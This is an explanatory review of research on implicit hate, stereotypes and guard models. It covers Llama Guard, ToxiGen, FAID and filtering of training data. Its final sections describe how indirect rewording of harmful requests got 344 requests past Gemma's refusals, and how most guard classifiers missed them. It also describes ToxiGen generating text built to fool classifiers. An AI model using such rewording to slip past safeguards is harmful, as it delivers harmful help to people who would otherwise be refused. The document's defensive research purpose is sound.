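Bias can also appear in a combination of traits that are each harmless alone. To look for it, Gutman and Gilead (2026), in *From Myth to Model*, had GPT-4 Turbo invent 252 Americans and write a 100-word biography of each. Half had Jewish names, and each half included one man and one woman of every age from 18 to 80. The researchers instructed the model to imagine being a novelist who was good at matching names to character traits, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli study finds that AI regurgitates antisemitic stereotypes*.

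Jeffay (2026), in *AI regurgitates antisemitic tropes reflecting human bias, study finds*, describes a study in which researchers removed names and any references to religion from characters' biographies, then had a model rate the characters. The model rated those who had started with Jewish names as more competent, privileged, dominant, self-controlled and obsessive, but less warm, friendly, likeable and community-minded. People in the United States gave similar ratings, which suggests that the difference was in the biographies and not just in the model's judgement of them. The pattern appeared again with DeepSeek-V3 and Mistral.

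No guard model should block a biography of a brilliant, reserved lawyer called Ethan Katz. Many of the traits are compliments, but Gutman and Gilead point out that together they resemble an old antisemitic image of Jews as clever, powerful and cold. When the researchers asked the models which fictional characters best fitted the profiles, the models chose characters such as Hannibal Lecter and Michael Corleone for the Jewish profile, and Charlie Brown and Marge Simpson for the other.

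The design probably encouraged the effect by prompting the model to use names as clues, as a novelist does when picking names to suit a personality. Two of the comparison names, "Tyler Johnson" and "Kyle White", could also suggest a different social class from "Gabriel Horowitz" as well as a different religion, and class might explain part of the difference in competence and privilege. A comparison with other names that suggest professional families would help separate the effects of class and religion.

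When people ask chatbots to write fiction, a cold, brilliant Jewish character in one story is a creative choice, but the same character in thousands of users' stories would spread a stereotype that none of them had asked for.

### An audit that doesn't need an answer

Some models won't complete an insulting sentence with the name of a group. *How Can You Tell if Your Large Language Model Could Be a Closet Antisemite?* (Dutta, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) therefore presents an audit that measures which group a model leans towards, whether or not it answers. The audit covered five open models from 2023 and 2024: Mistral 7B and two generations each of Llama and Gemma.

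The audit uses 1,000 sentences with the group's name removed. Of these, 900 come from a collection of stereotypes that people had identified in online posts, and 100 come from toxic text written by language models. For each sentence, the method works as follows:

1. It takes a list of 10 or 20 groups that could fill the gap.
2. For each group, it measures how much the descriptive words raise the model's probability of naming that group. It does this by removing the words in different combinations and averaging the changes, a calculation known as a Shapley value.
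3. It converts the results into shares that add up to 100% across the groups.

Averaging over all the sentences gives each group a share B(*g*). If the model leaned towards no group in particular, every one of the *n* groups would have a share of 1/*n*. The overall bias score measures the distance from that:

KL = Σ B(*g*) × log( *n* × B(*g*) )

With four groups and equal shares of 25%, the score is 0. With shares of 40%, 20%, 20% and 20%, it is about 0.05.

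Llama 3 had the lowest overall score on both sets of sentences. On the 100 toxic sentences, Jews were among the three groups with the highest shares in four of the five models. Gemma 2 leaned more strongly towards both Jews and Muslims than the original Gemma, so newer versions were not always better.

The audit may not measure prejudice, because its scores can't distinguish a model that is biased from one that has only learned whom a stereotype targets. The researchers demonstrate the method on a sentence about the Holocaust, for which Llama 3 correctly leans towards Jews. By the same logic, a model that has learned which group antisemites accuse of controlling the world should lean towards Jews when given that accusation. A good hate speech detector needs that information.

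It is also not certain that the audit exposes bias behind a refusal. When Dutta and colleagues asked for the missing word directly, Mistral named a group, Llama 3 repeated the prompt and Gemma 2 returned nothing. They count the last two as failures to comply, but a model that repeats its prompt may have misinterpreted the task. Many of the sentences are also openly hateful, including calls for violence, so the results aren't specific to stereotypes in harmless language.

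### What developers train against

Leidinger and Rogers (2024), in *How Are LLMs Mitigating Stereotyping Harms?*, argue that developers train models less thoroughly to avoid stereotypes than to avoid abuse. Training for both equally thoroughly might shrink some of these gaps. OpenAI's stated targets for ChatGPT were hate, harassment, self-harm, sexual content and violence. Meta's for Llama 2 were criminal activity, hateful and harmful activity, and unqualified advice. Stereotyping would probably come under hate in both lists, alongside far more conspicuous material that also needs developers' attention. Leidinger and Rogers add that reports on newer models seldom discussed bias, and that none of the popular test collections they reviewed covered stereotyping.

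They then had seven open models complete partial questions about 171 social groups, in the style of a search engine's suggestions. Measured by the number of toxic completions, safety training had mostly worked. Five of the models produced six or fewer each and Sailor produced 12, although Falcon produced 162.

Other measures were less reassuring. A classifier that estimates how favourably a text portrays a group, known as its "regard", gave the models average scores between 12 and 41 out of 100 for positive regard. Refusals also seemed to depend on particular words, which looks much like the shortcuts that trained classifiers learn. Several models consistently refused to complete questions containing "gay" but seldom refused those about bisexual or asexual people.

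When the researchers removed the formatting that tells a model it is in a chat, toxic completions rose from 1 to 136 for Llama 2 and from 0 to 155 for Starling. The training had changed how these models behaved as chatbots without removing what they had learned earlier. (Falcon, which hadn't learned that formatting, produced fewer toxic completions without it.)

These results support the argument only indirectly. A low regard score can mean that an answer is neutral, so the score doesn't count stereotypes, and the models could write only about 20 tokens (a dozen or so words) per answer. Company policies have also changed, and Meta now has a rule against perpetuating stereotypes. But Llama Guard 4 applies that rule to one conversation at a time, so it can catch a stated stereotype but not a pattern across many conversations, like the one in the job table.

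### Stereotypes and facts about disadvantage

Stricter rules against stereotypes could also block true statements about how groups are treated. "Orvans are lazy" attributes a trait to people because of their group, while "Orvans are more often out of work because employers reject them" describes how employers treat them. Both associate Orvans with not working, and a classifier that has learned to flag that association might flag both.

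Researchers can also mistake knowledge of discrimination for bias. One sentence in the audit by Dutta and colleagues says that a group is denied the right to have children, and the model has to fill in the group. The intended answer is LGBTQ people. A model that gives this answer may know something about discrimination, but the audit counts it towards the model's bias score just as it counts an answer that completes a sentence calling a group greedy.

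Crime figures can be used to promote a stereotype without any offensive words. Hofmann and colleagues note that African Americans make up about 12% of American adults but 33% of prisoners, and they cite this as evidence of racial disparities in criminal justice. Someone else could use the same accurate figures to imply that Black people are naturally criminal. A safeguard would have to consider what the writer was using the figures to argue, as well as the wording.

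A model without any of these associations would be less useful. Jessica points out that people may want it to retain some historical facts, such as that men used to hold most jobs outside the home in many countries. Bai and colleagues warn that a model with no associations might be unable to recognise a stereotype.

A fact about a group becomes a stereotype when a chatbot assumes it applies to an individual member. If many Orvans work as cleaners, a chatbot should say so when asked about employment statistics. But the 200 applicants had identical CVs, so that fact was no reason to suggest different jobs. An operator could check for this by resubmitting each CV with only the name changed and comparing the suggestions, which a filter reading a single answer cannot do.

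## Training on categories of hateful content

Even for a filter that reads one text at a time, developers can label more than whether each training example is harmful. They can label the kind of harm, such as hate or violence, or the kind of hate, such as a stereotype or a threat. They hope that learning to tell these apart will teach the model more about what a text means and make it rely less on shortcuts.

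### What a category adds to "unsafe"

Suppose a developer labels the softened remark about Orvan families "unsafe". That label alone doesn't show whether the problem is the insult or just the mention of Orvans. If the label is "stereotype", a model has to group the remark with stereotypes about other peoples, which may share none of its words.

But a model trained on categories can still learn to rely on slurs. If most examples labelled "hate" contain slurs, a slur predicts "hate" just as well as it predicts "unsafe". The benefit of training on categories therefore depends on how the developer defines them and which examples go into them.

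### How Llama Guard learned its categories

*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta trained its first guard model. Meta started with Llama 2, a general language model with 7 billion parameters, and trained it on examples that each paired a conversation and a list of category descriptions with the correct verdict. Llama Guard 4 uses much the same format.

A single category covered both hate and violence. It included encouraging violence, as well as statements that "advocate discrimination, contain slurs, or voice hateful sentiments" against people because of characteristics such as race or religion. This definition mentions slurs but not stereotypes, which Meta's current rule includes. A labeller could have counted the softened notice about Orvans as advocating discrimination, but would have had less guidance on a stereotype stated without any recommendation.

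The researchers took the opening prompts for the conversations from a collection published by Anthropic and had a Llama model write the answers, some of which were refusals. Meta's red team, which normally looks for weaknesses in AI systems, labelled 13,997 pairs of prompts and answers. They put 1,750 of the prompts under violence and hate and 3,915 under criminal planning. The published counts don't separate hate from violence, or explicit hate from implicit.

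During training, the model gives a probability to each possible next piece of output. The usual loss, which the training program tries to reduce, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct output. For a hateful request, that is:

loss = −log P("unsafe") − log P(hate category | "unsafe")

Suppose the model gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.8, which adds about 0.22 to the loss, and then gives the right category a probability of 0.25, which adds about 1.39. With only a safe or unsafe label, the loss would be 0.22, and the model would have little left to learn from this example. With the category included, training keeps adjusting the model until it can also predict the kind of harm.

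Inan and colleagues also wanted the model to follow whatever list of categories it received. They randomly removed categories that an example didn't violate from the list. In other cases they removed the categories that it did violate and changed the correct answer to "safe". A hateful request could therefore be labeled safe if the list didn't include hate.

### From Meta's test set to other people's

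Inan and colleagues compared filters by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision over all levels of recall and has a maximum of 1. Llama Guard scored 0.945 on prompts from its own dataset, 0.847 on a test set from OpenAI and 0.626 on ToxicChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Scores on this measure tend to be lower when harmful items are rarer, so unfamiliar material may not explain the whole drop. Llama Guard still did better on ToxicChat than OpenAI's filter (0.588) and Perspective API (0.532).

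On OpenAI's test set, replacing Meta's category definitions with OpenAI's raised Llama Guard's score from 0.837 to 0.847 without retraining. Adding two to four examples for each category, some of them hard negatives, helped more, raising the score to 0.872.

The earlier training also made new rules easier to learn. After further training on only 20% of the ToxicChat training data, Llama Guard did about as well as an ordinary Llama 2 trained on all of it. But ToxicChat covers many kinds of toxic content, so this result doesn't show whether Llama Guard got better at recognising implicit hate.

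None of these tests compares category labels with plain ones. Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026), in *GLiGuard*, come closer with a much smaller guard model, which has 0.3 billion parameters. It gives a verdict and also a separate probability for each of 14 categories. For the categories, the loss is:

loss = −Σ [ *y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*) ]

Here *p* is the probability that the model gives to a category, and *y* is 1 if the category applies and 0 if it doesn't. The sum runs over all the categories, so training penalizes the model for labeling a violent but not hateful text as hateful, as well as for missing hate.

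The researchers compared two ways of using the trained model. One used only its safe or unsafe label, while the other also flagged any text the model assigned to a harmful category. They scored both by F1, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Using the categories raised the average F1 from 87.0 to 87.7 on five sets of prompts and left it at 82.7 on four sets of answers. The improvement came mainly from openly harmful prompts. On OpenAI's test set, F1 fell from 73.0 to 69.0 because the categories caused more false alarms.

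Both versions used the same trained model, so the comparison doesn't show whether learning the categories improved the verdict. Testing that would require a separate model trained without the categories. GLiGuard's categories don't seem to have stopped it from reacting to isolated words, since it labelled the question "What is your least favorite part about family gatherings?" as hate.

### Three ways to divide implicit hate

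Guard models usually have a single category for hate. Researchers have tried dividing implicit hate into narrower categories, and their schemes use different criteria.

In *Latent Hatred* (2021), ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues sorted implicit hate speech mainly by its message. They collected tweets that leading American hate groups posted between 2015 and 2017, then used a classifier and two word lists to remove the openly offensive ones. Their Implicit Hate Corpus has six main classes. Three had too few examples, so the researchers added more.

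| Class | What the tweet does | Tweets at first | Tweets after additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| White grievance | Presents the majority as the real victims of racism | 1,455 | 1,538 |
| Incitement | Celebrates the in-group's power or praises hate groups | 1,176 | 1,269 |
| Stereotypes and misinformation | Links a group with traits such as criminality, or denies events such as the Holocaust | 1,032 | 1,133 |
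| Inferiority | Implies that a group is worth less than others | 241 | 863 |
| Irony | Demeans a group through sarcasm, humour or satire | 134 | 797 |
| Threats | Threatens a group's safety, rights or opportunities | 57 | 666 |
| Other | | 58 | 80 |

A classifier trained on the first batch found some of the additions, and others came from two existing datasets. ElSherief and colleagues warn that the tweets found by the classifier may be unusually easy to classify, and that those from the existing datasets may contain shortcuts.

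For each implicit tweet, annotators also named the target and wrote the implied message. For the softened remark about Orvans, they might have written "Orvans" as the target and "Orvans don't contribute" as the message. These annotations give a model much more to learn from than a class label does.

Wei and colleagues object that these classes don't follow a single principle. Irony is a way of expressing something, whereas inferiority is a message, so one tweet can easily belong to both. Their own six "codetypes", such as pun and argot, describe only how the writer disguises the hate. To choose them, they narrowed 43 rhetorical devices to ten, had annotators sort 200 Chinese posts, and kept the six most common devices, which covered about 80% of the posts.

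Wang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?*, instead sort comments by the information a detector needs to interpret them. Shallow comments have a fairly obvious meaning, targeted comments refer indirectly to a particular person, place or event, and context-dependent comments are ambiguous without their background.

The next table applies all three schemes to the coded and softened sentences about Orvans. The choices are illustrative, and an annotator could reasonably disagree with some. The last column gives Fleiss' kappa, which measures how much the annotators in each study agreed, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

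| Scheme | "We don't need any more Tuesday guests" | Orvans would prefer a place that "expects less" | Agreement in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit Hate Corpus | Threat | Stereotype | 0.55 to 0.61 |
| Codetypes | Argot | Other | 0.43 |
| Information needed | Targeted | Context-dependent | 0.62 to 0.70 |

The softened sentence doesn't fit any of the six codetypes because it has no code, pun or obvious metaphor. A scheme based on disguises may therefore help detect coded terms but do little to detect polite insinuation.

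Agreement was only moderate for the codetypes and somewhat better for the other two schemes. In the Implicit Hate Corpus, all three crowd workers agreed on whether a tweet was hateful for only 45.6% of the tweets. The six classes were too subtle for the crowd workers, so the researchers trained three assistants to apply them. The assistants rejected about 15% of the tweets labelled as implicit hate as not hateful. A model trained on such labels also learns some of the annotators' uncertainty, and a test set with the same labels may count a reasonable answer as a mistake.

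### Adding codetypes to the input

Wei and colleagues tested their codetypes on the Implicit Hate Corpus, ToxiCN, a collection of Chinese posts, and ISHate, a collection of English ones. They used three open models, two of them based on Llama 2, and compared each model's results with and without codetypes.

The simpler method used a prompt describing the six codetypes to have a model classify a sentence as implicit hate or neutral. This worked poorly. On ToxiCN, the best F1 was 0.65 with codetypes and 0.66 without them. About half the posts in ToxiCN are hateful, so flagging every post would score about 0.67.

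In the other method, the researchers gave a model each sentence along with the names, explanations or examples of the codetypes, then trained a small classifier on the model's internal activations. For the smaller Llama model, the best versions raised F1 from 0.63 to 0.70 on the Implicit Hate Corpus, from 0.76 to 0.80 on ToxiCN and from 0.66 to 0.73 on ISHate.

Those are the best of 21 combinations, so they probably overstate what a developer would gain by choosing one in advance. Some combinations made detection much worse, and in the worst case F1 on ISHate fell from 0.55 to 0.14. Wei and colleagues found that more information about codetypes could lead a model to label neutral statements about sensitive groups, or harmless internet slang, as hateful.

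The small classifier also learned only two labels, implicit hate and neutral, so the experiment tests whether describing categories to a model helps, not whether training it to recognise them helps.

### Sending comments to different detectors

Wang and colleagues do train a model to recognise their three categories. In their system, FAID, a small language model first sorts each comment, having learned from five labelled examples of each type. The comment then goes to one of three detectors:

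- **Shallow** comments go to another small model, which classifies them in a few hundredths of a second.
- **Targeted** comments go to a large language model, which explains what they refer to. A smaller model then classifies each comment together with its explanation.
- **Context-dependent** comments go to a large language model with a written guide to inferring the missing background. During training, the system tests the guide on labelled comments and revises it after reviewing the model's reasoning.

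The researchers compared FAID with 11 other methods, including GPT-4 on its own, AmpleHate (which looks for the target of a comment) and DuPL (which has language models generate arguments about possible hateful meanings). The next table shows FAID's results and the best result from any other method on each measure.

| Dataset | FAID, accuracy | Best rival, accuracy | FAID, F1 | Best rival, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
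| SBIC (English) | 82.3% | 79.6% | 82.4 | 81.3 |
| LHd (English) | 69.6% | 66.9% | 71.5 | 74.0 |
| State_ToxiCN (Chinese) | 74.7% | 74.0% | 73.0 | 81.2 |
| ProsCons (Chinese) | 91.3% | 89.2% | 91.4 | 88.9 |

FAID had the highest accuracy on all four datasets, but by less than three percentage points, and a rival method had a higher F1 on two of them. The difference in F1 matters most on State_ToxiCN. If the study calculated F1 the same way for every method, the scores there imply that AmpleHate correctly flagged about 57% of all comments as hateful, and FAID only about 34%. FAID would then have missed much more hate, and its slightly higher accuracy would come from raising fewer false alarms.

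Matching comments to detectors seemed to help with the harder types. On SBIC, FAID classified 80.9% of context-dependent comments correctly, compared with 66.2% when the researchers sent them to the quick detector. But for shallow comments, the slow detector beat the quick one on three of the four datasets, so sending those comments to the quick detector mainly saves time. FAID took 1.84 seconds per comment on SBIC, compared with 6.40 for DuPL.

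The categories may not account for all of FAID's advantage over other methods. Its detector for targeted comments also trains on the test comments, using its own predictions as labels. This lets the detector adapt to the material before the final test, though it doesn't reveal the correct answers. A fairer comparison would let the other methods train on the test comments in the same way.

### ToxiGen and hate without slurs

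Finer categories don't help much if nearly all the examples in them are explicit. ElSherief and colleagues report that about 70% and 74% of the hateful tweets in two widely used collections contain swearwords. The share in the Implicit Hate Corpus is 3.2%. The researchers who built the two collections had searched for listed offensive terms, so they mostly found hate that contained them.

In *ToxiGen* (2022), Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues tried to generate the missing examples by showing GPT-3 sets of sentences about a group, either all harmless or all hateful, and having it write more like them. This produced 274,186 statements about 13 groups, about half of them hateful, and 98.2% contained no slurs or swearwords.

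The ToxiGen dataset has roughly equal numbers of hateful and harmless statements about each group. This balance was meant to keep classifiers from learning to treat the mention of a group as a sign of hate. A classifier could learn to do that from one earlier dataset, in which more than 93% of the posts that mentioned Jewish people were toxic.

The researchers made 14,174 of the statements especially difficult. As GPT-3 wrote, their program scored possible continuations in two ways and gave each equal weight:

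score = 0.5 × log P(language model) + 0.5 × log P(classifier's wrong label)

The first term favours natural text, and the second favours text that an existing classifier would get wrong. The program could therefore produce hateful statements that the classifier would label harmless, and harmless ones it would label hateful.

Training existing classifiers on ToxiGen improved their performance by 7% to 19% on three collections written by people, including the Implicit Hate Corpus. These gains are better evidence that the training carries over to other text than a high score on ToxiGen would be. However, the classifiers were much weaker than today's guard models, so newer ones may gain less. Hartvigsen and colleagues asked GPT-3 to mention the groups by name, so the collection mainly covers stereotypes and softened hostility and is much less useful for learning coded names.

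### A filter trained on explicit comments

A replication study from May 2026 used ToxiGen to test a safeguard that had learned from mostly explicit material. Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, studied DExperts, a method that changes a model's choice of words as it writes. It uses an "expert" model trained on harmless comments and an "anti-expert" trained on toxic ones:

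P(word) ∝ P(base) × ( P(expert) / P(anti-expert) )^1.5

If the anti-expert assigns a word four times the probability that the expert does, the multiplier is (1/4)^1.5, or one-eighth, which makes the word much less likely to appear.

Surana and colleagues applied DExperts to GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019. On ordinary web text, 95.8% of the model's continuations were safe without DExperts and 100% were safe with it. On prompts from ToxiGen, 98.5% were safe with DExperts. They attribute the remaining failures to the anti-expert's lack of exposure to implicit hate.

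That explanation is plausible, but a difference of 1.5 percentage points is weak support for it. The study gives no result for ToxiGen without DExperts, so DExperts may have removed a larger share of the toxic text there than it did from the web text. The continuations were also longer, up to 30 tokens instead of 20, which left more room for toxic text. But Perspective API, which scored the continuations, is poor at detecting implicit hate, so the true failure rate may have been higher.

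The study also reports that DExperts took 60% longer on ToxiGen and suggests that the difficult prompts required more work. But the length limit was 50% higher there, which could explain most of the extra time.

### Whether a model must see hate to recognise it

Training a model to recognise implicit hate requires examples of it, but many developers filter hateful text out of the data a model first learns from. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that this filtering can backfire.

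Their explanation concerns how a model represents ideas internally. A model has more ideas to represent than it has separate directions in its activations, so some ideas have to share. For an idea *i* with direction *v*ᵢ, they define entanglement as its greatest overlap with any other idea:

E(*i*) = max |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ|, over all *j* ≠ *i*

A score of 0 means that an idea has its own direction in the model, and a score of 1 means that it completely overlaps with another idea. In a tiny artificial model, an idea overlapped less with others as its examples became more common. If the same is true of toxicity, a model trained on few toxic examples will have trouble separating toxicity from other things, and anyone who tries to suppress it will have the same trouble.

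To test this on real text, the researchers trained versions of OLMo-1B, a small open model. They used the same amount of text from C4 for each version but varied the amount from the forum 4chan, which made up between 0% and 25% of the total. Versions trained on more 4chan text were better at classifying ToxiGen statements as toxic or harmless. Few of those statements contain slurs, so the benefit extended to implicit hate.

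The models trained on 4chan also wrote more toxic text, but their toxicity was easier to correct. The table shows the average toxicity of their continuations of ToxiGen prompts, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Correction | C4 only | With 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to avoid toxicity | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on preferred answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
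| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Steering shifts a model's activations away from toxicity as it generates text. Strong steering made both the C4 model and the 4chan model worse at predicting ordinary text. But the 4chan model with weak steering was less toxic than the C4 model with strong steering, and it predicted ordinary text better.

These are small models. With steering, toxicity was lowest at 10% 4chan data and rose above that. Perspective API scored the continuations, so part of the improvement may come from replacing open hostility with stereotypes that the API misses. 4chan contains both slurs and coded language, and Li and colleagues didn't test which helped with recognition. Training one model on the openly abusive posts and another on the rest would help answer that.

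The evidence for filtering mostly concerns what models write. *DATE-LM* (2025) reports that adding a small share of unsafe examples to the training data of Llama 3.1 8B raised its rate of unsafe behaviour from 62% to 86% on one test, and by 4 and 9 percentage points on two others.

Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, rewrote hateful training text instead of deleting it. Their program generated several versions of each text and chose one that had low toxicity and a similar meaning. After further training on the rewritten text, GPT2-XL had an 18% chance of producing at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts, down from 42%. But the same classifier helped choose the rewrites and scored the results, so the model may partly have learned to write text that the classifier scores as non-toxic. The study also didn't test whether the model became worse at recognising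 hate.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) offers a way to reconcile the two sides. It found that filtering out text related to biological weapons durably prevented models from learning about them, whereas earlier studies had found no lasting benefit from filtering toxic text. The paper suggests that filtering can prevent models from acquiring precise knowledge, but not tendencies, such as rudeness, that don't depend on such knowledge.

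Coded hate involves both knowledge of a code and a tendency to be hostile. If *Deep Ignorance* is right, filtering training data could remove the knowledge of codes but leave the hostility. None of these studies tested this on coded terms.

A developer could avoid part of the problem by training the guard model, but not the chatbot, on hateful text, because users see only the guard's verdict. But a guard is usually built from a general language model. Inan and colleagues warn that Llama Guard's knowledge is limited by its training data, including the data used to train Llama 2. If a filter had removed the pages that explained a code, Llama Guard would have had to learn it from the labelled examples, which included only about 1,300 prompts about violence or hate.

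## Training on the same request in blunt and soft wording

A guard that has learned to sort harm into categories may still rely on blunt wording to recognize hateful requests. A developer could address this by training it on several wordings of the same request, all with the same label. In September 2026, after measuring how much wording affected existing safeguards, Karne tried this with the 647 harmful requests, each in indirect, plain and blunt versions.

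### How wording changes answers and flags

Karne sent every version eight times to Gemma 4 31B, an open chatbot from Google, and counted a request as answered if Gemma complied at least once. Gemma answered 12 of the blunt requests, 71 of the plain ones and 340 of the indirect ones. It refused the blunt version of 344 requests but answered a softer version.

To check whether the indirect requests were simply milder, Karne had Gemma's answers graded against the original requests instead of the softened ones. Two automated graders agreed that Gemma had given a harmful answer to 297 of the 344 requests (86%), and two human annotators judged nearly all of a sample of 200 answers harmful. Length doesn't explain the difference either. Guards flagged the plain versions far more often than the indirect ones, although the plain versions were the shortest and the indirect ones the longest.

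The next table shows how four guard models performed, each with its threshold set to flag 1% of harmless prompts. One of them, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, reasons from a written policy before giving a verdict. The last two columns divide the indirect requests by how Gemma responded.

| Guard | Blunt, flagged | Plain, flagged | Indirect, flagged | Indirect and refused by Gemma, flagged | Indirect and answered by Gemma, flagged |
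|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 94% | 77% | 15% | 26% | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard | 99% | 89% | 40% | 55% | 26% |
| WildGuard | 99% | 88% | 54% | 63% | 47% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 76% | 74% | 59% | 63% | 55% |

Gemma refused nearly all the blunt requests itself, so Llama Guard 3's apparent effectiveness on them adds little. Llama Guard 3 flagged about 14 of the 340 indirect requests that Gemma answered. Results were similar with a second chatbot, Qwen3-32B, which answered 27 blunt requests and 482 indirect ones.

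Combining guards helped little, because they tended to miss the same requests. Of the 344 requests that Gemma answered only in softer wording, gpt-oss-safeguard let through 153, the fewest of any guard. Flagging everything that either it or WildGuard flagged reduced this to 108, but the pair also flagged 1.8% of harmless prompts. With its threshold lowered to flag the same share of harmless prompts, gpt-oss-safeguard alone would have let through 116. When Karne held every pair to flagging 1% of harmless prompts, no pair combined in this way did better than gpt-oss-safeguard alone.

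*What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026) reports a similar pattern for instructions to robots. When the instruction only implied the harm, Llama Guard 3 raised no flag and a robot model completed the task in 75% of runs. With the most explicit wording, this happened in 3% of runs.

### The 130 hate and harassment requests

Hate and harassment made up 130 of the 647 requests, and Gemma answered half of them when they were worded indirectly. Every guard was more likely to flag the requests Gemma refused than the ones it answered. Llama Guard 3 was 3.7 times as likely to flag a refused request as an answered one. The ratio was 1.7 for both WildGuard and Qwen3Guard, and 1.3 for gpt-oss-safeguard. Across all four guards, it was 1.8 for hate and harassment, slightly worse than the 1.6 for all requests.

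These figures are rough. Only about 65 of the hate and harassment requests got an answer, and if Llama Guard 3 flagged 4% of them, as it did overall, its ratio is based on only two or three flags. The hate and harassment group also includes harassment of individuals. Karne breaks down the results by type of harm only for the indirect versions, so it doesn't show how much more often the guards caught hate in blunt wording. Since the three versions differ in directness, the results provide little evidence about coded terms such as "Tuesday guests", which a person can use in a direct request.

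### A harm reading that follows the wording

Karne looked at the guards' internal activations to see why they missed indirect requests. Subtracting a model's average activations for harmless prompts from its average for harmful ones gives a direction that roughly represents harm. A new request's harm reading is how far its activations lie along that direction, in standard deviations of the readings for ordinary harmless prompts.

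In Gemma, harm readings for the 344 requests were 3.8 standard deviations lower for the softer version that it answered than for the blunt one. In Qwen3Guard, the drop was 2.1 standard deviations. A monitor that uses Gemma's activations therefore has much the same weakness as Gemma. The three such monitors that Karne tested let through between 259 and 270 of the 344 requests, more than any of the guards except Llama Guard 3.

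A falling harm reading doesn't prove that explicitness affects the verdict, so Karne used steering to change the activations directly. The first step was to calculate a direction for explicitness from half of the requests:

explicitness direction = average of [ activations(blunt) − activations(indirect) ]

Karne then added this direction to Qwen3Guard's activations as it processed indirect requests from the other half, without changing their text. Gemma had answered all of these requests. In the table, a push of 1 is the average distance between the indirect and blunt versions of a request.

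| Size of push | Explicitness direction | Same, with the harm direction removed | Explicitness direction from harmless text | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| 0.2 | 57% | 40% | 47% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 57% | 70% | 28% |
| 1 | 100% | 85% | 96% | 26% |

Shifting a request's activations toward bluntness was enough to make Qwen3Guard flag it, while an equally large shift in a random direction made almost no difference. A bluntness direction derived from blunt and indirect versions of harmless prompts worked nearly as well as one derived from harmful requests. It also raised the harm reading by as much, so Qwen3Guard seems to represent bluntness and harm in overlapping ways.

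The test doesn't show that bluntness alone triggers a flag. Karne steered only harmful requests, and Qwen3Guard rarely flags harmless prompts that sound alarming, so bluntness may only strengthen a harm signal that the content already produces. Removing one harm direction also doesn't remove everything a guard represents about harm, which may be spread over several directions. Karne describes the result as consistent with the rest of the evidence, not as proof.

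### Retraining Qwen3Guard

If a guard has learned to associate harm with bluntness, different training examples might break the association. Karne retrained Qwen3Guard on 450 of the requests and kept the other 197 for testing, so that no version of a test request appeared in training. Karne then reset each retrained guard's threshold so that it flagged 1% of ordinary harmless prompts, and averaged the results over three training runs.

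The main measure was recall on the 105 test requests that Gemma answered when they were worded indirectly. Karne also counted false alarms on harmless prompts worded indirectly and on the harmless half of XSTest, whose prompts contain alarming words. The last column gives average recall on 24 other sets of harmful prompts.

| Training examples | Recall, indirect requests | False alarms, indirect wording | False alarms, alarming words | Recall, other test sets |
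|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original guard) | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 44% |
| Harmful requests as first written | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 46% |
| The same, plus hard negatives | 4% | 0.0% | 9.6% | 33% |
| Harmful requests in three wordings | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% | 64% |
| Harmful and harmless requests in three wordings | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% | 55% |
| The same, plus hard negatives | 91% | 2% | 8.3% | 44% |
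| Harmful and harmless requests in three wordings, with matched negatives and a penalty | 88% | 1.1% | 4.8% | 52% |

Extra training on the requests as first written raised the guard's recall to only 42%. That isn't surprising, because the harmful aim was explicit in all but 14 of the 647 requests.

When the guard was trained on all three wordings, its recall rose to 98%, and it caught every test request that Gemma had refused in blunt wording but answered in softer wording. However, it also flagged 16.1% of harmless prompts when they were reworded indirectly, compared with under 1% of the same prompts as people originally wrote them.

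The local mutual information (LMI) formula that Tasawong and colleagues applied to words can explain this if it is applied to a style of wording instead. The guard trained on 1,350 harmful examples, 450 of them indirect, and 1,350 ordinary harmless prompts. Suppose none of the harmless prompts were indirect. Indirect harmful examples would then make up 450 of 2,700, or about 0.167, and every indirect example would be harmful, twice the overall share of 0.5:

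LMI(indirect, harmful) = 0.167 × log(1 / 0.5) ≈ 0.116

Indirect wording would therefore be an excellent clue to the label. Replacing the harmless prompts with 450 others, each in the same three wordings, adds 450 indirect harmless examples. Only half of the indirect examples are then harmful, and the clue disappears:

LMI(indirect, harmful) = 0.167 × log(0.5 / 0.5) = 0

In the experiment, this change cut false alarms on indirect wording from 16.1% to 1.1%, while recall fell only from 98% to 89%. Some of the lost recall probably depended on the shortcut.

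Besides indirectness, the guard may have learned to recognise the style of the language model that wrote the new wordings. In the version that reached 98%, that style appeared only in harmful examples. Rewriting the harmless prompts with the same model removed this clue too.

### Hard negatives that taught the wrong lesson

Developers often reduce false alarms by adding hard negatives, which are harmless training examples chosen because they resemble harmful ones. Karne added 1,350 hard negatives from OR-Bench to the training data for the guard trained on both harmful and harmless requests in three wordings. False alarms on alarming words fell only from 9.4% to 8.3%, while recall on the other test sets fell from 55% to 44%, the same level as before any retraining.

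OR-Bench's prompts touch on sensitive subjects in indirect language, and all the ones added to the training data were labelled safe. Many attempts to persuade a chatbot to give harmful help use similar language, so the guard learned to treat such wording as safe even when the request was harmful. Its recall on test sets that use persuasion fell from 36% to 4%.

The same hard negatives reduced recall on indirect requests more when the guard hadn't been trained on harmful requests in indirect wording. Recall fell to 4%, compared with 24% for the original guard. With the three wordings in training, it stayed at 91%, presumably because those examples showed that indirect requests can be harmful.

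The guards with hard negatives also trained for twice as many steps, which could have affected the results. But another guard, trained for just as long on harmless requests in three wordings instead of hard negatives, kept a recall of 53% on the other test sets.

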